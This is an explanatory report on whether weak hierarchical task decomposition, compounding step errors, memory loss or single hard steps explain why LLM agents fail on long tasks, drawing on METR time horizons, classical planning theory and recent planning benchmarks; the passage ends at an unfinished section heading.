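# Is hierarchical task decomposition the bottleneck for long-horizon AI agents?

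## What decomposition, bookkeeping and a bottleneck mean

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the results. These agents handle short tasks well but fail more often as tasks get longer. Researchers agree on this pattern but disagree about its cause. One possible cause is weak hierarchical task decomposition. Decomposition means dividing a goal into subgoals, and it is hierarchical when those subgoals are divided into smaller ones. If agents divide their work badly or lose their place in it, better decomposition should let them finish much longer tasks. Other researchers blame small errors that add up, failures of memory, or single steps that the model cannot do.

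### The agent and its loop

Most agents run the same basic loop, which *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes in four stages. The agent observes its environment, which might be a web page, a terminal or a database. It chooses an action based on its instructions and what it remembers, then executes it, which changes the environment. Finally, it updates its record of the current state, and the loop starts again. Each action or update is a step, and the full record of observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt is a trajectory.

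The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, turns that text into actions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists parts of the scaffold that include the control loop, the protected area where tools run, the layer that reads and writes memory, the logic for retrying after a failure, and the coordination of any sub-agents. Scaffolds differ a good deal. David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, says in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that in many of METR's scaffolds the model proposes several actions, reviews them and picks the best. He adds that GPT-2, a 2019 model, fails completely inside such a loop, so a scaffold cannot make up for every weakness in the model.

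A model's context window is the amount of text it can attend to at one time. When a trajectory outgrows the window, the scaffold has to summarise the earlier part or drop it. Chen and colleagues distinguish long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory, and find that the literature often treats the first two as one problem. The number of steps a task needs is a property of the task, the size of the window is a property of the model, and whether information survives from one step or session to the next is a property of the whole system. An agent can carry out a task of several hundred steps through a small window if the scaffold summarises aggressively, at some risk to accuracy. Even a model with a very large window may begin every session without any information from the last one.

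### One task and the jobs inside it

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its online shop to a new database. The agent must keep every customer and order, and must never change the payments schema (the definitions of the payments tables and their columns), because another team maintains it. Several of the database failures that Wang and colleagues present as representative would fit this task closely.

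The agent first has to choose subgoals. Sensible ones would be to list the existing tables, make a backup, create the new tables, copy the data, rewrite the queries in the shop's code, test everything, switch the shop over and retire the old tables. Some of these divide further. Copying the data means copying customers, products and orders, and a large orders table may need to be copied in batches. An agent that overlooks a nightly reporting script that also reads the old database has chosen its subgoals badly, even if it carries out each of them well.

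The subgoals also need an order. Each order record refers to a customer, so the customers should be moved first, and the backup has to be kept until the transfer is complete. In one of the cases from Wang and colleagues, the agent deletes the backup too early, so it can't restore the data when the migration fails. Decomposition here covers both choosing subgoals and working out their order and dependencies. It is one form of planning, which means deciding what steps to take and when. Lookahead is another. An agent about to delete the old tables might simulate what the shop's code would do a minute later, predict the errors and hold off, without using a list of subgoals.

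Subgoal bookkeeping means keeping track of which parts of a plan are done, in progress or blocked. Halfway through the migration, for example, the customers are done, the orders are at batch 40 of 100, and the query rewriting is blocked until the new column names are final. Bookkeeping is different from decomposition, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent can write an excellent plan and then lose its place in it, for instance by announcing that a half-finished migration is complete. The two problems also need different remedies, since a checklist in a file may fix bad bookkeeping but won't fix a plan that left out the reporting script.

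Execution means carrying out the steps of a plan that is already fixed. Here it consists largely of writing correct database commands. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that assumes every table has a column called "created_at" and keeps inventing similar names in its queries. An agent can make this kind of error even when its plan is sound.

The agent also has to keep to constraints. The company states its rule about the payments schema once, at the start, and the agent must follow it for the entire run. In the matching case, a cleanup step late in the task proposes dropping an index on the payments tables, although the user's instruction is still in the interaction history. A larger context window would not have helped, because the instruction was already in the context. In another case, the agent works from part of a warehouse's schema because its memory retrieval returned an incomplete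 copy. Better retrieval would have supplied the missing information there.

Finally, the agent has to recover from errors, its own and other people's. A colleague may rename a column during the migration while the agent keeps writing queries against the old names. Or the agent may build an intermediate table, fail to filter out deleted records, and base all its later work on the result. Comparing the row counts early on would take a step or two and expose the mistake. If the mistake is found only after the switch-over, the agent may have to start again.

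These jobs overlap in practice. If the agent drops the payments index, one reader of the trajectory could reasonably see a bad plan for the cleanup and another a forgotten constraint. Wang and colleagues therefore allow a failed trajectory to carry several labels. They note that a planning failure can stem from forgetting, in which case tracking constraints explicitly would be a better fix than more training in planning.

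### Three measures of length

A claim that agents fail on long tasks depends on what "long" means, and researchers measure length in at least three ways. The simplest is to count the steps in the trajectory. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports averages of 28 steps on SWE-bench (real software issues), 33 on TerminalBench (command-line work) and 10 on BixBench (biological data analysis), with the longest runs reaching 200. Step counts are useful for describing what an agent did, but they depend on the agent as well as the task. An agent that retries the same broken copy command fifty times produces a long trajectory even if the task is short.

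A second measure excludes the agent's inefficiency by counting the effective actions the best possible agent would need. Wang and colleagues, who build their benchmark on this idea, count eight for finding and buying a pair of wireless headphones under $200 on a shopping site. It is hard to decide what counts as one action. If the shop has twelve tables to move, and each needs creating, copying and checking, the minimum might be 36 actions, or just one if the agent writes a single script for all of them.

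The third measure is the time a competent human takes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), mainly at METR, had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Their examples range from picking out a shell script among four file names (three seconds), through fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), to speeding up a financial backtesting tool by writing custom GPU code (eight hours). Measuring human time doesn't require defining an action, so it can put very different tasks on one scale. Rein said in the AXRP interview that the number of actions a task requires is one intuition for what human time is meant to capture, but that this number is very hard to pin down.

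The time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to the number of steps it takes an agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents usually take fewer actions than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. In September 2025 Rein said that agents take roughly 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks, with a great deal of reasoning before each. Some tasks take people hours chiefly because they demand expertise. One of Rein's examples is an attack on a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm, where the hard part is knowing which published attacks apply and how to adapt them. If an agent fails at this task, the failure may have little to do with subgoals, even though the task takes people hours.

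Measuring tasks by how long they take people has its own problems. On a small set of METR's internal coding issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a task's length depends heavily on who does it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's later suite, the time is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement. They also found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but climbs steadily outside that range. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

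### The time horizon and tasks that split

METR uses human time to define its best-known statistic. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. To find it, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures. One way of writing that curve is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

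where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls away with length. When *t* equals *h* the odds are even. The 80% horizons in the study were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% ones, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would manage four successes in five only on tasks of about 20 to 30 minutes.

The time horizon measures task difficulty and does not directly measure how long an agent can run unattended. It also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something besides length clearly affects whether it succeeds. The exact horizons are also uncertain.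 ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons have nonetheless grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's measurements in November 2026.

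The most important part of the definition for decomposition is its rule about what counts as one task. METR requires a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people, or a thousand parallel copies of a model, could share them out. Searching a ten-million-word text for one fact counts as short for the same reason. METR's example of a long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

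The rule excludes the easiest cases of decomposition from the measurement. If the company asked for a thousand unrelated spelling corrections on its website, a few lines of code could hand them out one at a time, and the agent would face a thousand short tasks. Tasks that still count as long under METR's definition can't be split up this way, so they are by construction the ones where decomposition is hard. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, lengthen tasks in two ways, one of which is to join several independent tasks into a single assignment. This tests whether an agent can keep track of several goals, but METR would mostly count it as short work.

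The pieces of a task can depend on one another and still be obvious, so that dependence does not by definition make decomposition the bottleneck. Any experienced engineer could list the main stages of the database migration in a minute, yet nobody could do them all in parallel, because each relies on the one before. An agent given that list might still fail on a query or forget about the payments schema. The debugging task is harder in a different way, because nobody can write the list at the outset. METR's definition covers both kinds of task, but only the second makes it hard to choose subgoals.

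### What makes something a bottleneck

In this report, a bottleneck is the factor whose improvement would raise success most if everything else stayed the same. It may not be the factor that caused the most failures in past runs.

For example, suppose the agent attempts the migration 100 times and fails 80 times. A reviewer finds badly ordered subgoals in 50 of the failures and a forgotten constraint in the other 30. Suppose also that 45 of the 50 badly planned runs would later have needed a query that the model cannot write. Perfect planning would then rescue only 5 runs, raising the number of successes from 20 to 25. If a timely reminder of the constraint would rescue 24 of the other 30, it would raise successes from 20 to 44. Memory is therefore the bottleneck, even though planning errors are more common.

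The factors in this example also interact. Teaching the model to write the difficult query would not save any of those 50 runs by itself, because the bad plan makes them fail first. Fixing the plan as well would save all 50. A test that improves one ability at a time would miss most of that gain.

There is also no reason to expect all agents to have the same bottleneck. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model, according to the cause of failure. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of the GPT-4 failures and only 2 of o1's, while giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. Failures from poor planning or tool choice changed little, from 4 to 6. The samples are small and o1 was failing at harder tasks, so the comparison can't be used to rank the causes, but it suggests that the mix of failures changes as models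 improve.

Experiments in artificial settings support this. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) gave models perfect help with one ability at a time in three simple games. Removing clutter from the model's history helped most in a list-editing game but hurt performance in a grid-navigation game. It also helped the smaller models but made the larger ones do worse. Wang and colleagues report that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. A claim that decomposition is the bottleneck therefore needs to specify the model, the kind of task and its length.

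### The rival explanations and the evidence

There are four main explanations for failure on long tasks. The first is that agents choose poor subgoals, put them in the wrong order or lose track of them, so that even competent steps produce the wrong result. The second is that each step carries a small risk of error, and over many dependent steps those risks compound until failure is nearly certain. The third is that agents lose or ignore information they need later, such as an early constraint or the outcome of a previous attempt. The fourth is that longer tasks are more likely to contain a step that is too hard for the model or calls for judgement it lacks. This last explanation fits METR's recent finding that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

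Some researchers test these explanations by reading failed trajectories and labeling what went wrong. This describes real failures but, as the invented migration runs showed, cannot by itself establish what a repair would achieve. Others use oracle interventions, in which they make one ability perfect and measure the change in success. This method comes closest to the definition of a bottleneck, but someone must know the right answer at every step. Rakhsha and colleagues chose simple games because that knowledge is seldom available for real work.

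The remaining approach is to keep the model and change the scaffold, for example by making the agent write a plan first or by giving each subgoal to a separate sub-agent. These experiments can use realistic tasks, but their results are harder to interpret because changing the scaffold rarely affects only one ability. If the agent doing the migration does better with a checklist, the list may have improved its subgoals, helped it track where it was in the task, or repeated the rule about the payments schema at every step.

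## The case that weak decomposition holds agents back

The argument for better decomposition is older than language models. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of a task, and good subgoals can greatly slow that growth. If agents can't find good subgoals, making each step a little better won't help them much on long tasks.

### Watchmakers and safes

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found AI research, gave the argument its classic form. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so a phone call costs him only a few parts'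 work. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Simon counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, when most of them run to the full ten.)

The watchmakers lose work to interruptions, so the parable equally supports the view that small errors compound and the view that weak decomposition holds agents back. Simon's example of a safe is about search. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a thief who tries combinations blindly needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the thief needs about 500. The clicks help so much because the thief learns at once that a subgoal is complete, and because the right setting for one dial doesn't depend on the others.

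Few real problems divide into parts as independent as those of the faulty safe. Simon calls the more common case a "nearly decomposable" system, in which the parts affect one another only weakly. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions. The temperature evens out within a room in hours but takes days to even out across the building, and by then one thermometer per room is enough. The database migration has some of this structure. Whoever rewrites the shop's queries needs the final column names, but not the batch size someone else chose for copying the orders. An agent can therefore work on one part with a short summary of the rest.

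### What three subgoals save

If an agent has 10 choices at each of 12 steps, there are 10<sup>12</sup> possible sequences. If someone gives it correct intermediate goals to reach after steps 3, 6 and 9, it faces four searches of 10<sup>3</sup> sequences each, or 4,000 sequences in total. At a million sequences a second, checking every sequence would take more than eleven days for the single long search and four milliseconds for the four short ones combined.

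With *b* choices per step, a task of *L* steps and a subgoal every *k* steps, the comparison is between

$$b^{L} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{L}{k}\, b^{k}$$

The first expression grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the second grows linearly. Doubling the task to 24 steps raises the first count to 10<sup>24</sup> and the second to 8,000. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) gives the same result for programs that plan in outline before filling in the detail, but only under certain assumptions.

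This arithmetic overstates the case for decomposition, because a language model doesn't try sequences blindly. It has a good idea of which actions are plausible, so the effective number of choices per step is usually well below 10. With two plausible choices per step, the 12-step task has 4,096 sequences, and subgoals reduce that to 32. If the model already knows the right action at every step, subgoals save no search. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks where the model has little idea what to do next.

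### What the saving assumes

The four short searches work only if the agent can get from each subgoal to the next. An outline leaves out details, and sometimes those details make the outline impossible to carry out. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang modeled search in which each outline has some probability of being turned into a working plan. When that probability is below one, the planner may have to abandon an outline after filling in some of its details and look for another. In experiments with two hierarchical planners, abstraction made search more efficient only when most outlines could be completed, and it sometimes made the planner slower than one with no hierarchy.

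The subgoals also have to be fairly independent. In Bacchus and Yang's analysis, if *r* neighbouring stretches of the plan interact, the planner has to solve them together, which means searching about *b*<sup>*rk*</sup> sequences. If two of the four stretches in the 12-step task interact, the total rises from 4,000 sequences to about a million. That is still far fewer than without subgoals, but if all four interact, the subgoals no longer reduce the search.

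In *Macro-Operators* (1985), Richard Korf calls subgoals "serializable" if an agent can complete them in some order without ever having to undo one. Rubik's Cube has no obvious set of serializable subgoals. Once some pieces are in place, the player generally has to move them to position the rest, and this was true of every published solution Korf knew of. He also searched all 3,674,160 states of the smaller 2×2×2 cube and tested four natural measures of progress, such as the number of pieces in their correct positions. None correlated positively with the true distance from the solution. An agent could therefore keep an accurate list of completed pieces and still have little idea how much work remained.

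Korf's remedy was the macro-operator, a stored sequence of moves that disturbs the finished pieces, puts them back and adds one more. His program learned a full set with about as much computation as it took to solve a single puzzle without them. Korf also pointed out that subgoals sometimes interfere only because they are badly chosen. If the goal is a tower with block A on B and B on C, a planner that starts by putting A on B will have to take it off again before it can put B on C. If it adds the subgoal of putting C on the table and works upwards from there, it never has to undo anything.

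Finally, someone has to find the subgoals, which the 12-step example took as given. Decomposition shrinks the search only if the agent knows something about where the subgoals should go. If every sequence leads to a different state, the agent could be in any of a billion states after step 9. An agent that doesn't know which of them is right must try the last three steps from each, which brings the total back to 10<sup>12</sup>.

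Finding subgoals doesn't always take much computation. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* showed that many standard planning benchmarks become easy when the planner pursues one fact at a time, and that a simple blind search can both divide a compound goal into subgoals and achieve them. But those benchmarks state their goals as lists of facts, which supply the candidate subgoals, while the instruction to move a shop to a new database includes no such list.

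### Task networks and options

Planning researchers usually solved this by writing the decompositions down in advance. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) defines hierarchical task network (HTN) planning as starting from an initial state and a sequence of tasks. Some tasks are primitive, so the agent can execute them directly. The rest are compound, and the planner breaks them into simpler tasks by applying methods. Each method is a rule for splitting one kind of task under specified conditions. The planner keeps applying methods until only primitive tasks remain, and those form the plan.

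In the migration, "move the orders" would be a compound task with perhaps two methods. One, for small tables, runs a single copy command and then a check. The other, for large tables, copies a batch, checks it and repeats. If the planner picks a method that can't produce a complete plan, it can go back and try the other. But it can't create new methods, so the nightly reporting script will be left out of every plan unless an existing method includes it.

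Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, has a similar idea called the option. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out the options framework in 1999. An option has three components:

$$\omega = (I, \pi, \beta)$$

The initiation set *I* contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy *π* chooses the agent's actions while the option runs. The termination condition *β* gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches a given state. For a delivery robot, "leave the building" might have every indoor location as its initiation set, a policy that gives the direction to move from each one, and a termination condition that ends the option at the front door.

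The agent can then choose among options as if they were single actions. If a delivery takes 200 movements but only four options, the robot makes four high-level decisions, and the one that caused a late delivery is much easier to find among four than among 200. Chen and colleagues trace the modern practice of dividing an agent into a planner and workers back to options and to feudal reinforcement learning, in which a manager sets subgoals for workers.

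### Why finding subgoals is harder than using them

Both frameworks cover what an agent can do with a decomposition, but not where the decomposition comes from. This has been the main complaint about HTN planning. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) attributes the controversy over the method to its need for well-structured domain knowledge, and *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes how long people take to write that knowledge down. Knoblock called designing abstractions by hand "largely a black art".

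Decomposition is difficult partly because the right abstraction depends on the problem. Knoblock's example is a robot that moves boxes between rooms. The planner can usually leave doors until later, since the robot can open them as it goes. But if the goal is to have a particular door closed, the planner can't leave that door until later. Knoblock's program ALPINE builds a separate hierarchy for each problem, in at most 4.5 seconds on the machines of the time. However, it needs a complete formal description of every action and its effects, which an agent working in a company's software rarely has.

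Bad decompositions can also look fine. Korf mentions two that never require the agent to undo anything. One treats the whole goal as a single subgoal, and the other makes every subgoal "move one step closer to the solution". Neither saves any search. A system that learns options from reward alone can drift towards either extreme, with one option that does the entire task or many options that each last a single step, because both can earn the full reward. A subgoal is good if it also helps with other tasks, and a system that trains on one task gets no evidence of whether it does.

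Language models can get round the authoring problem by proposing decompositions on request. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) connects an HTN planner to ChatGPT. When the planner has no method for a task, it prompts ChatGPT to break the task down, then generalises the answer into a reusable method. In two domains, this reduced calls to ChatGPT, and the planner solved at least as many problems as before.

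Models have done much worse when asked to write a whole hierarchy in a formal language. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025), Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues had models translate planning problems from plain English into formal descriptions. About 20% of the flat descriptions were syntactically valid, compared with 1% of the hierarchical ones. *A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning* (2025) reports an earlier test in which a basic language-model planner got 4% of its plans right and produced no correct hierarchical decompositions. These results are weak evidence about how well models choose subgoals, because both tests used simple prompting and a model that can divide a job well can still make syntax errors in an obscure planning language.

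### LeCun, Russell and Kambhampati

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made hierarchical planning central to *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The paper proposes a system that learns to predict the world at several levels of detail and plans at each of them. LeCun often uses the example of a trip from New York to Paris. The traveller plans to get to the airport and catch a flight, then plans how to get to the airport, and so on down to standing up from a chair. Nobody could plan the whole trip as a series of muscle movements. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun accepted that language models can produce the upper levels of such a plan if their training text covers something similar. He denied that they could do the same for the lower levels, and said that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the levels for itself. (His argument that errors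 compound as a model generates text is a separate one.)

LeCun's argument is more persuasive for robots than for software agents. Very little text describes how to stand up from a chair muscle by muscle, but the lowest-level steps of a database migration are commands, and models are trained on vast numbers of them.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, listed the discovery of abstract actions among the breakthroughs that human-level AI still needed. An abstract action, such as "go to the airport", stands for a huge number of small movements. Russell argued that programs could plan with abstract actions that people supplied, but that nobody understood how a machine could learn the hierarchy from experience. He was writing before language models could produce usable plans. These models can now draw on the abstract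 actions that people have named and written about, so his claim now matters most for inventing new ones.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, makes a different criticism. His 2024 paper with colleagues, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argues that models retrieve something resembling a plan and can't reliably tell whether it is correct. It proposes that models suggest plans and separate programs check them. Kambhampati has since softened the first of these claims. Later in 2024, he, Karthik Valmeekam and Kaya Stechly found that OpenAI's o1 solved nearly all of a set of small block-stacking problems, and about half of them when the names were disguised. They called this a major improvement but still wanted external checks, because the model's answers weren't guaranteed to be correct.

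### Planning benchmarks since GPT-3.5

Most of the evidence in that debate came from Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. PlanBench, a widely used test set, presents such problems in ordinary language. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes PlanBench's "Mystery" version, which keeps the rules but renames the objects and relations so that a model can't rely on the meaning of words like "stack". *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), summarising work from 2023 and 2024, says that standard models consistently failed on problems with more than a few blocks, even when they reasoned step by step.

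Those results are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The researchers also made a disguised version of each problem by replacing all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

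| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Some of the valid plans ran to several hundred steps. The models used far more computing power than the conventional planners, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still trailed Scorpion Maidu in several domains, including planetary rovers, where it solved 16 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. But these results contradict the general claim that language models can't plan.

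Their implications for decomposition are less clear. These problems come with a full list of the actions, their effects and the starting conditions, and nothing unexpected happens. A model that solves them can put hundreds of steps in a workable order, which is only part of what the migration requires. The old failures were ambiguous too. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the terms in a set of Blocksworld problems while leaving the optimal plans unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%, entirely because the model wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules did not allow at that point. Those look more like errors in single steps than badly chosen subgoals.

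### Recalled plans and unfamiliar tasks

The main objection to the decomposition view is that models may not need to search for subgoals, because they have read so many of them. Recipes, project plans, textbooks and migration guides all contain decompositions that people have already worked out. Simon allowed for this when he named previous experience as a source of guidance alongside trial and error, and noted that retracing the path to an earlier solution can eliminate the search. For a standard database migration, recalling the usual stages is a good way to plan.

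Models seem to do this. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning on Blocksworld and found that it often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table, then building the towers from the bottom up. This is wasteful, but it relies on the ordering Korf recommended, in which nothing has to be undone. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes a model that treated a jumble of facts about blocks as a set of towers, probably because it already knew the puzzle. The researchers therefore rewrote the problem.

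Defenders of the decomposition view can reply that recall works only when someone has already written down a similar breakdown. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, a 2025 review, reported that models which broke tasks into subtasks struggled once a task was more complex than the examples in their prompt. The disguised problems of Corrêa and colleagues partly test this reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, did well on them. It often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names and never recognised the other four. If it depended on recalling a known puzzle, the disguise should have hurt it far more in the domains it didn't recognise, but it lost a net seven problems in each group.

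However, renaming everything in a puzzle doesn't change its structure. A harder test is a problem whose solution nobody has written about. On the topological puzzles in *MindTopo* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.2% on the planning tasks, although it had beaten the conventional planners on competition problems. It also scored 19.2% on tasks that required reasoning about the puzzles without planning, so it may have misunderstood them before it had to choose a subgoal. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the main test, scored 49.8% on planning and 59.5% on reasoning. On the easiest level it scored 81.9% on planning, against 99.9% for people. Models are still far behind people on these puzzles, but most of the best model's gap already appears on the tasks that don't require planning.

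ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to a task with no familiar breakdown. It consists of interactive puzzle games that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, describes as having no stated rules or goal. A player has to discover what counts as progress before it can choose any subgoals. Low scores on this test became weaker evidence for the decomposition view after OpenAI investigated the results of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to letting the model retain its earlier reasoning and to compaction, which condenses a long history to fit in the context window. In one game, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved anything beyond the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings. The model could already find the necessary subgoals, but it had been losing what it learned.

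Later scores also depend heavily on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this scaffold lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes (2026) reports a score of 99.9% for the same model with an alternative scaffold called a provider adapter. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter by December 2026. These results make it hard to maintain that current models can't work out subgoals in an unfamiliar setting.

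A result in mathematics supports the same conclusion. Simon used the attempt to prove a difficult theorem as an example of searching through a maze. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in graph theory with no finished proof for the model to reproduce. The model may still have assembled the proof from familiar techniques, as mathematicians often do, so the result doesn't show that it invented a new kind of subgoal.

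The decomposition view is easier to defend if it is limited to tasks where feedback is slow or unclear and the model has no similar solution to recall. A game level or a proof gives fairly quick and clear evidence of whether an idea has worked, like the clicks of Simon's faulty safe, but many long tasks don't. An engineer repairing a complex system may work for days before learning that an early subgoal was wrong, and a model may have no similar repair to recall. If weak decomposition is the bottleneck on such tasks, giving an agent the right subgoals should raise its success rate more than improving its memory or its individual steps would.

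## The case that small errors compound

An agent with perfect subgoals can still fail if every step carries a small risk of error and the task has enough steps. In the database migration, one wrong copy command among a hundred correct ones may lose orders. On this view, long tasks are hard mainly because there are more chances to fail. Lowering the error rate or giving agents a way to repair errors would then help much more than better plans.

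### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*. This probability is the same at every step, and an error at one step makes errors at other steps neither more nor less likely. Suppose also that the agent never repairs anything, so a single error ruins the task. The agent gets through two steps with probability *p* × *p*, and through *t* steps with probability

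$$P(\text{success}) = p^{t}$$

Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the length of task the agent can complete at that rate:

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the achievable task about ten times longer. If the migration takes 100 steps, an agent with 99% step accuracy completes it in about 37% of attempts, and one with 99.9% accuracy in about 90%. Requiring a higher success rate makes the achievable task much shorter. In the table, the agent that completes 69 steps half the time can be trusted with only one step if the user wants 99% success.

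### Two readings of the same formula

In a talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun (2024) used this formula to argue that language models are "doomed". He defined *e* as the probability that any one token (a word or piece of a word) takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. His slide described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land reported that he repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025.

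The argument depends on the value of *e*, which the slide does not give. If *e* were 1%, a model would have a 50% chance of making an error within about 70 tokens. Yet language models wrote some valid plans of several hundred steps for the competition problems in the last section. If such a plan has 300 steps of ten tokens each, a model with a 1% error rate would write it correctly about once in 12 trillion attempts. So either the error rate is far lower or many errors do not prevent a correct answer. Models that reason before they answer can notice a false start and leave it out of the answer.

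Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model can't recover. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun acknowledged in his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption.

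The optimistic reading keeps all three assumptions. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that small improvements in step accuracy also compound. An agent that goes from 99% to 99.9% step accuracy gains only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it can handle tasks ten times as long. To double its 50% length from 64 steps to 128, an agent must raise its accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%. The next doubling takes only another 0.27 points. Progress can therefore appear to slow on a benchmark of short tasks while the length of task an agent can complete keeps doubling.

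LeCun and Sinha's group agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether developers can keep halving the error rate, which the formula can't predict.

Some controlled tests do produce the predicted decline. *How Fast Do Agents Rot? (2026)* analyses 10,664 trajectories and finds that success falls geometrically with length, as *p*<sup>*t*</sup> does. The rate of decline depended almost as much on the type of task as on the model. Among three families of streaming tasks, success fell fastest in cipher, where one misapplied early edit invalidates everything that follows, however well the model reasons afterwards. The no-recovery assumption is therefore built into cipher, but many real tasks leave more room to recover from an error.

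### Ord's half-life

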